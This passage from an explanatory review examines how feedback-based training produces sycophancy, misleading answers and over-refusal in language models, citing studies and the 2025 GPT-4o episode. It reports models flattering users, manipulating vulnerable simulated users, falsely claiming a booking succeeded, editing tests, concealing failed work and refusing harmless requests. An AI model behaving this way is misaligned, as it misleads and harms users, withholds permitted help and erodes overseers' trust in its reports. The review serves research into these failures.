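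| Claims | Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers, strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. This is the bias that Shapira's account requires.

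A reward model can learn sycophancy even from appropriate rewards. If most users in the comparisons are right, it can learn that agreement is good in general and then reward agreement with users who are wrong. The linear correction that Fein and colleagues tried on reward models did not fix this failure to generalise beyond the rater distribution. Sharma's hardest misconceptions are a different case, because those raters could not tell which answer was true.

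Replacing raters with an AI judge does not reliably remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model with 20 such rubrics and with 20 others that favoured the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second, compared with 37.9% with a neutral judge. The effect is small, and the team had picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

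### When users rate answers to their own prompts

A rater can favour agreement out of kindness to the user or because they share the user's mistake. Raters who wrote the prompt themselves are especially likely to share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such "author-coupled" feedback produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than feedback from independent raters. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI blamed a sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which were author-coupled feedback.

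No study has tested the conjecture directly. The Chatbot Arena result fits it, because voters there judge answers to their own prompts. But Anthropic's crowdworkers, whom Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe as choosing as if they had written the requests, showed a much weaker preference than Arena voters for agreement with invalid moral claims, and a slightly stronger preference for agreement overall. The datasets also differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the answers and the instructions to raters. A direct test would show the same pairs of answers to the author of each prompt and to an independent rater, train a reward model on each set of choices, and compare how strongly the two models favor agreement.

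## Sycophancy in deployed assistants and its effect on users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. It trained the update with rewards that now included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies to their own prompts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the release started.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

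After the update, ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

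OpenAI tests many small changes separately and combines them into one update. During reinforcement learning, it uses several reward signals to score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update changed how training used feedback from users, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

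A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose that, when a user is wrong, the primary signal scores a correction half a point above an agreeing answer, while the signal from users scores the agreeing answer one point higher. If the users' signal has 20% of the weight, the correction still earns 0.2 points more in combined reward. At 40%, the agreeing answer earns 0.1 points more.

OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but no test required for release measured it. The A/B test was a poor substitute because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well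 on it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each model before launch, said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

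The company then committed to treating problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence of them is qualitative and the A/B test results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and publish fuller release notes.

### What the episode reveals about feedback from users

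OpenAI's two accounts of the sycophancy in GPT‑4o emphasize different causes. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer one, published a few days later, attributed it to several changes and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither describes a training run that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown.

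The episode also doesn't show that hired raters are safer, because OpenAI did not disclose what made up its primary reward signal, which could have included human comparisons, AI judges or written rules. It more clearly shows that an update can win users' approval and pass the usual tests while making the model noticeably more sycophantic.

There are still reasons to expect users' ratings to be riskier. Users often believe the mistakes in their own prompts, have a personal stake in the advice, and, unlike most hired raters, have no written instructions to follow. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to send an angry email to their sister also rates the reply before finding out how she reacts.

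### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. They did so because some requests, such as for advice about a family argument, rarely have an answer that researchers can look up. A model can affirm users even while contradicting them, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you".

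The study, published in *Science*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do:

endorsement rate = explicit endorsements / (explicit endorsements + explicit non-endorsements)

| Prompts | Number | Average endorsement by models (%) | Endorsement by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 87 | 39 |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51 | 0 |
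| Statements describing potentially harmful conduct | 6,560 | 47 | Not measured |

The human answers to the requests for advice came from Reddit users and professional columnists. The harmful conduct included forging a former supervisor's signature and lying about having posted paperwork.

The paper's abstract says that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", meaning a difference of 49 percentage points. Elise Is Overthinking It's *When the Robot is a Suck-Up* gave this reading, but The Decoder reported the figure as a percentage. For requests for advice, the paper gives a gap of 48% and describes it as a difference from a human baseline of 39%. In the study's preprint, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), people endorsed the user's action in 369 of the 943 answers that took a clear side, or 39.1%, and the models' average was 87.4%. The gap is therefore about 48 percentage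 points, and the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did.

However, these rates exclude replies that took no explicit side, which made up 57% to 86% of the models' replies to the requests for advice, depending on the model, and 68% of the human ones. When all replies are counted, the models explicitly endorsed the user's action about 25% of the time and people about 12%. The models' rate is still twice as high, but the gap shrinks to 13 percentage points, and two models (Mistral-7B and a Qwen model) did not clearly endorse users' actions more often than people did.

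The Reddit result is also limited, because it cannot separate sycophancy from poor judgement. The human rate is zero because the team selected only posts whose authors the community had condemned. In the main test, models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model guessing at random would have sided with the author about half the time. The models did so 51% of the time on average, which means they often contradicted the community. A fuller test would also measure how often models condemn authors whom the community had cleared.

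Models differed most in how often they endorsed harmful conduct, from 22% for the Qwen model to 71% for one from DeepSeek. GPT-5 took a clear side in only 8% of cases, and it endorsed the conduct in 57% of those. The team ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the models are now several generations old.

### How agreement affects the people who receive it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from Reddit and read an AI-written reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either reasonable or "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

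People who received the supportive version were more convinced that they were right. On a seven-point scale, the differences were 2.0 and 1.5 points for the imagined conflicts and 1.0 for the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

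Yet people rated the supportive version's answers 9–15% higher for quality. In the live chats, they also trusted that version 8–9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgement. A warm, informal tone did not significantly change that effect either.

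Participants also did not seem to notice the bias. Stanford University (2026) suggests that this is partly because the models rarely told users directly that they were right. For example, one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship.

These large randomised experiments provide strong evidence that an assistant's stance can change how people see a conflict. It is less clear how much of the change came from sycophancy, because the experiments compared a supportive assistant with a critical one and had no neutral condition. The one-point gap in people's confidence could also come from the supportive assistant raising it by half a point and the critical one lowering it by half a point. Cheng and colleagues say they considered neutral replies,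 but readers often took them as approval.

The finding about what people preferred has the same limit. Participants unsurprisingly preferred to return to a model that supported them rather than one that called their behaviour morally unacceptable, but the experiments don't show whether they would also prefer it to one that kindly set out both sides. The conflicts in the live chats were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right to stand their ground. "Dependence" in the paper's title refers to a stated intention after one session, not to behaviour over time.

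### How approval can feed back into training

If users rate agreeable answers more highly, training on those ratings makes the next model more agreeable. If users also return more often to agreeable models, those models will have better usage figures when a company decides which version to release. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy, and call for behavioural audits before release.

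Studies have found evidence for separate parts of this loop, but none has tested the whole loop. The experiments support the link from agreement to higher ratings, and the GPT-4o episode suggests how ratings can affect both training and release decisions. Evidence on actual use is weaker. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. This is a correlation, and people with stronger delusions may both talk longer and draw more endorsements.

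Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated the training part of the loop. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training and let it talk to users played by other language models. After each round, they retrained it on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using KTO, a relative of DPO that can learn from ratings of single answers instead of pairs.

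Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted that encouragement. In another setting, it tried to book travel with a tool that always failed. Simulated users reacted badly when told of the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% did, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the rest appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

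Such a small minority can be enough because the formula for the optimal policy applies to each prompt separately. If a prompt reveals that the user is susceptible, other users' ratings do not change which answer earns the most reward. With hired raters, however, a model normally has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who write the conversations themselves.

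Two safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training examples. The other safeguard used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

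Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Scores on Sharma's sycophancy tests and on a toxicity test often barely changed, and did not change at all when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce targeted manipulation if the feedback rewards it. It doesn't measure how often real users give such feedback. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. Real signs of vulnerability may also be harder for a model to detect than a written character description.

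### Sycophancy in newer models

Companies report large drops in sycophancy since the GPT-4o episode. On the benchmark site Wizwand, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for standard GPT-5 and 4 for GPT-5's reasoning version, but does not describe the test. Wizwand's page on early A/B tests reports that sycophancy in real conversations with standard GPT-5 fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1, according to the fact-check *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026).

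The trend continued in June 2026 with Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's system card describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but the model also gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, Anthropic's term for replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

Independent results are less encouraging. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* (2026) lists sycophancy rates from a benchmark that tests whether models hold their position when a user keeps pressing them to change it. The rate was 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, 53% for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and 34% for the much older GPT-4o. With only 100 test cases, each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 points, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o is probably too large to be chance.

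*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) tested five chatbots on diagnostic questions about the mouth and jaw. Some prompts included a misleading hint, and others attributed the wrong answer to an authority. The rate of sycophancy ranged from 12.5% for Grok with a misleading hint to 54% for Gemini with an appeal to authority. Across all five chatbots, the appeal to authority nearly tripled the odds of sycophancy.

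Part of that sycophancy did not make the diagnoses less accurate. The study counted both cases in which a chatbot abandoned a correct diagnosis and cases in which it would have been wrong anyway but switched to the user's error. The rate was higher for the second kind in eight of the ten combinations of chatbot and prompt. A chatbot that cannot interpret an X-ray may reasonably give weight to a specialist's opinion, so switching from one wrong answer to another is less worrying than abandoning a correct one.

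### Caving, validation and praise

These measurements conflict partly because they cover different behaviours. A model can abandon a correct fact when the user disagrees, validate something the user has done, or praise the user's work. One assistant might call a business plan brilliant but still point out that the rent is higher than the expected revenue. Another might hold to the correct date of a battle but reassure a user who reads their partner's messages that doing so is only setting a boundary.

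Three models appear both in the SYCON-Bench results and in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues:

| Model | Sycophancy on SYCON-Bench (%) | Endorsement, requests for advice (%) | Endorsement, harmful conduct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 16 | 94 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 91 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 47 | 94 | 71 |

Llama 4 Scout was about a third as sycophantic as DeepSeek V3 under pressure, but the two endorsed users' actions almost equally often. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, and the exact versions may differ between the tests. Still, a good score for resisting pressure doesn't guarantee good advice about personal conflicts. Measuring praise requires a separate test, such as the feedback test by Sharma and colleagues.

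### How much agreement is appropriate

An assistant is often right to agree with a user, and someone who has just lost a job may need comfort before criticism. How often an assistant agrees therefore means little without a standard for how much agreement is appropriate in the situation.

For factual questions, researchers can ask the same question with and without the user's mistaken belief. Any extra errors must then come from the belief. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) used this method to test whether friendliness makes models less accurate. The researchers fine-tuned five models on real conversations after rewriting the answers in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content the same.

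On plain questions, the warm models made errors 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user also stated a wrong belief. Sycophancy therefore accounted for the smaller part of the lost accuracy, since most of the loss occurred even when there was no user belief to agree with. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness without stating a wrong belief.

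The team then fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning itself probably did not cause the errors. The warm models did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that lost accuracy on the knowledge test. All this training used example answers and no preference comparisons, so the effect does not require human raters.

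Personal advice has no such neutral version, so Cheng and colleagues used the judgements of outsiders as a baseline. Outsiders have no stake in the conflict, but they also have no relationship with the person asking. The Reddit baseline reflects the norms of one mostly American community, though crowdworkers' judgements gave similar results.

Meng (2026) accepted in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that the experiments had established a causal effect, but raised questions about the method and its interpretation. Cheng and colleagues replied, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that the right human baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. Users may want an adviser, an editor or a neutral outside opinion, sometimes from the same chatbot, and these roles call for different amounts of agreement. The team chose outsiders as the baseline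 because many people regard AI as neutral. They left open whether models would look more or less sycophantic compared with close friends, who may be more supportive but also have to live with the consequences of their advice.

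## Errors that raters cannot detect

Raters can usually recognize flattery even when they prefer it, but finding many other faults takes time or knowledge they lack, so they reward the answer that looks right. A policy can learn to support its answers with plausible quotations long before it learns to answer hard questions correctly, so training may improve how its answers look faster than it improves their substance.

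### How a missed error earns reward

Suppose that raters approve every correct answer, 30% of well-presented errors and 10% of plain ones, and that an answer's reward is its chance of approval. Training mostly favours correct answers, which have a reward of 1, on questions that the policy sometimes gets right. If the policy never gets a question right, training can only favour one kind of error over the other. At β = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a well-presented error by about 7.4. If the two kinds were equally common before training, 88% of the errors are well presented afterwards. Raters then approve 28% of the answers to these questions instead of 20%, although every answer is still wrong.

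Human raters may not read answers closely. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. On some trials, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". The explanation page did not show the two answers side by side, so the test measures memory as well as attention.

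### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism with human evaluators on two tasks. In the reading task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

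The team trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

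The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which came from before RLHF and which from after.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
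| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed, and with the Chatbot Arena reward model it stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so better answers cannot explain the rise.

The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained models as with the originals. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). After training, the reading model's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more believable. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator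 wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the original model's program failed at least one of the evaluator's tests but passed 58% of the full set.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for true correctness. The models then answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often than after training with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the problem came from what the imperfect rewards failed to check, not from reinforcement learning in general.

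### How far the experiment resembles production training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code for the reading task cut each story to about 480 tokens before it reached the policy. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. Because the policy usually lacked the information to answer and the reward models could not check its answers, training could teach the policy little except how to sound convincing.

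Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They used the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose.

The critique weakens the original result without overturning it. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. The corrected policy still answered 28% of questions wrongly, and nobody has measured how convincing those errors are. The code for the programming set-up also cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the effect is unknown. Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that the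 limited information was part of the design, because human evaluation has similar limits in practice.

Like production training, the experiment used a standard algorithm and ordinary human votes, and nobody instructed the models to mislead. But a commercial developer would try to avoid training a model on questions about text it cannot see, and would combine many tasks and kinds of reward. The human results are therefore good evidence that optimisation can make errors more convincing when neither the policy nor the reward model has the facts, but weak evidence about how often this happens in commercial models.

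### A shopping assistant that had the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. The team studied a shopping assistant, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, that could see a table of product features while the customer could see only prices. They varied the table's entries for the feature the customer wanted and recorded how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had it.

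| Entry in the assistant's table | Claimed the feature before RLHF (%) | Claimed the feature after RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| No information | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

An AI judge also checked for four kinds of misleading language. All four became more common in the shopping task, but increased less in BullshitEval, a broader set of 2,400 scenarios.

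| Category | Meaning | Rise in shopping task (points) | Rise in BullshitEval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent text with no useful content | 39.8 | 9.4 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 26.8 | 9.9 |
| Paltering | True statements that give a false impression | 57.8 | 7.9 |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without evidence | 55.6 | 9.4 |

Paltering, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, was also the category most strongly linked to bad purchases after RLHF. The team scored each outcome from −1, for buying a product without the wanted feature, to 1, for buying the cheapest product that had it. After RLHF, paltering was associated with a score 0.89 lower, compared with 0.49 lower before RLHF.

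The claims about features are firmer evidence than the four categories, because people labelling the same texts barely agreed on which categories applied. Prompts can also produce such language without further training. When the team told assistants to serve both the user and a company, unverified claims rose by about 26 points in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The before-and-after comparison is a clean test of one reward. A larger Llama model stood in for human raters, playing a customer who rated the conversation before learning what the product was like. Raters who could see the feature table would presumably have penalized the false claims.

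### Misleading without intent

None of these experiments shows that a model deceives in the ordinary sense, which is to say something it believes is false in order to mislead. In the example where raters miss 30% and 10% of errors, training favours well-presented errors even if the policy has no representation of the rater. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they found "unintended", meaning only that the developers did not intend it. Their reading model usually lacked the information to know that its answer was wrong.

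Liang and colleagues tried to separate indifference from lying with a Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability that a model gives a statement in a multiple-choice test and whether it asserts that statement to the user. An honest model has an r near 1 and one that consistently lies has an r near −1, so both have an index near 0. If a model's claims are unrelated to its probabilities, the index is 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, which suggests that it made models more indifferent to the truth.

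The index also rises when a model's confidence threshold for making a claim falls. Suppose a model's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Its index is 0.13 if it asserts every statement to which it assigns a probability above 50%, and 0.48 if the threshold is 10%, even though its claims depend entirely on its probabilities in both cases. A lower threshold may explain some of the measured rise.

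In these results, the assistant comes closest to lying when it claims that a product has a feature listed as absent, because it has the correct information. Even so, it could have a general habit of promising features. Better evidence of intent would be a model that made false claims mainly when it could tell that the user had no way to check.

### Feedback after the outcome

Someone who rates advice immediately must guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have a model simulate the user's decision and its outcome before the rater scores the advice. If the simulated user buys a television and discovers that it lacks the 8K resolution they wanted, an assistant that talked them into buying it gets a poor rating.

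The team trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after simulated outcomes. AI raters gave both sets of ratings. The team then tested both versions in a shopping study with 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
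| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (%) | 64 | 23 |

People were about equally satisfied with the two versions at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown which one gave better advice. The difference in outcomes is large, but the task suits the method unusually well because the customer wanted one feature and the simulation could draw on the facts about each product. A simulation could catch the early-exit penalty missing from a summary of a tenant's lease only if it included both the penalty and a tenant who moves out early. The team acknowledges that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

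### Helping raters check

Developers can also directly help raters find errors, but the effect depends on which errors they find. In the earlier example, an aid that halves both miss rates, to 15% and 5%, reduces the share of well-presented errors after training from 88% to 73%. An aid that halves only the miss rate for plain errors raises that share to 92%. Raters using the second aid would be more accurate on the original answers, but after training they would approve about as many errors as they would without it.

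Model-written critiques are one such aid. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an early result in which critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes later work by McAleese and colleagues (2024), whose trained critics caught more bugs in code than unaided people. For naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, although people working with a critic did so less often than the critic alone.

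*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured how such help affects raters' accuracy. Crowdworkers checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But raters did better than the AI on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident. Using majority votes from raters for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the raters the AI's search results and selected quotations raised it to 91.3%, with about 29% fewer errors than the AI made alone.

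Showing raters more of the AI's work did not reliably help. On the uncertain sentences, quotations and search results raised individual accuracy from 71% to 79% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. The benefit faded as raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided individuals reached 82.7% on the full set. Quotations no longer helped with the uncertain sentences, and the full assistance, which included the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy.

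Experts can also miss an AI aid's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from an AI judge whose output contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct output. Even after spotting an error, they often left their own ratings unchanged. Wen's evaluators also had relevant experience. Several ways to improve on their performance, such as allowing more time or using more raters per answer, make feedback more expensive.

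### Rewards that a program can check

When a program can verify an answer, a persuasive explanation does not increase the reward, but the program still has to check what matters. Wen's programming reward came from a program that ran only two simple tests, and the model learned to write code that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, on the ICLR Blogposts site, describes models that edited the tests or retrieved stored answers from the scoring system.

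A reward that checks only the final answer, even perfectly, also doesn't score what the model says about its own work. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, first taught small models to admit when they had failed to solve an arithmetic puzzle, then trained them with a reward only for solving it. Across 20 runs of the same procedure, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles, but the share of its failures that it admitted varied more, from 26% to 90%. It falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of its failures. A 7-billion-parameter model did so in 2% to 59% of its failures across 19 runs.

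The smaller model admitted 63% of its failures on average, compared with 68% before this training, so the reward did not consistently train it to hide them and left the behaviour largely to chance. Feng and colleagues could not tell whether a model that stayed silent had recognised its error. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point on failed answers made admissions much more consistent, but the 1.5-billion-parameter models then solved fewer puzzles.

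## Why models refuse harmless requests

Raters who miss a false claim can still recognise a refusal, and they are usually right to prefer one when a request is dangerous. But a model trained on that preference can over-refuse, which means it declines harmless requests too. For example, someone who asks "How can I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a program, but the question shares the verb "kill" with requests for help with murder. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines.

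### How refusal spreads

Many safety comparisons use prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful answers. In such data the word "kill" nearly always comes with violent intent, so a reward model can predict raters' choices about equally well from either. Suppose refusals win 98 of 100 comparisons whose prompts contain "kill". A reward model that relied on the word alone would score refusals log(98/2), or 3.9 points, higher than helpful answers. If the starting policy refuses to explain how to kill a Python process 1% of the time, optimal training against this reward model raises that rate to 33% with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1 and to 96% with β = 0.5. Adding 96 comparisons in which helpful answers to harmless "kill" questions beat refusals would cancel the word's effect, and the reward model would then have to use the rest of the prompt.

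Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that their first policy trained on human safety comparisons refused every harmless request in their test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the safety data had a refusal among the low-ranked answers, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data had this effect even though it made up only 1% of all the comparisons.

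The team then added a refusal as a losing answer for every harmless prompt and retrained the policy. The new policy answered about 84% of the harmless test requests. This is strong evidence that missing comparisons caused most of the problem.

Correct examples can also push a model the wrong way. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied how a training update on harmful prompts changes a model's response to a harmless look-alike. For a small update,

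change in log-odds of refusing ≈ η · (overlap with refusing − overlap with helping)

Here η is the learning rate, and the overlaps measure how closely the update matches one that would teach the model to refuse the look-alike and one that would teach it to answer. If the overlap is 0.5 with refusing and 0.2 with answering, and η is 0.1, one update adds 0.03 to the log-odds of refusal. A hundred similar updates add 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20 unless other examples counteract them. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, updates from harmful prompts overlapped more with refusing look-alikes than with answering them.

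Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse requests with no alarming words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked how a small Qwen model responded to one ordinary prompt while it learned to refuse harmful ones. The model's probability of refusing the ordinary prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training.

### Evasiveness in early assistants

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) reported that some early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers thought a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to get a very good harmlessness score, and easier to learn than being helpful.

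The way feedback was collected made models more likely to refuse harmless requests. When crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, they chose the more harmful of two replies to expose as many weaknesses as possible. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few excellent replies, such as ones that explain why a request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it. Reward models trained only on these comparisons did worse than chance at predicting which answers people found helpful. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem.

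In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed the problem to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. After one objectionable question, the assistant could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

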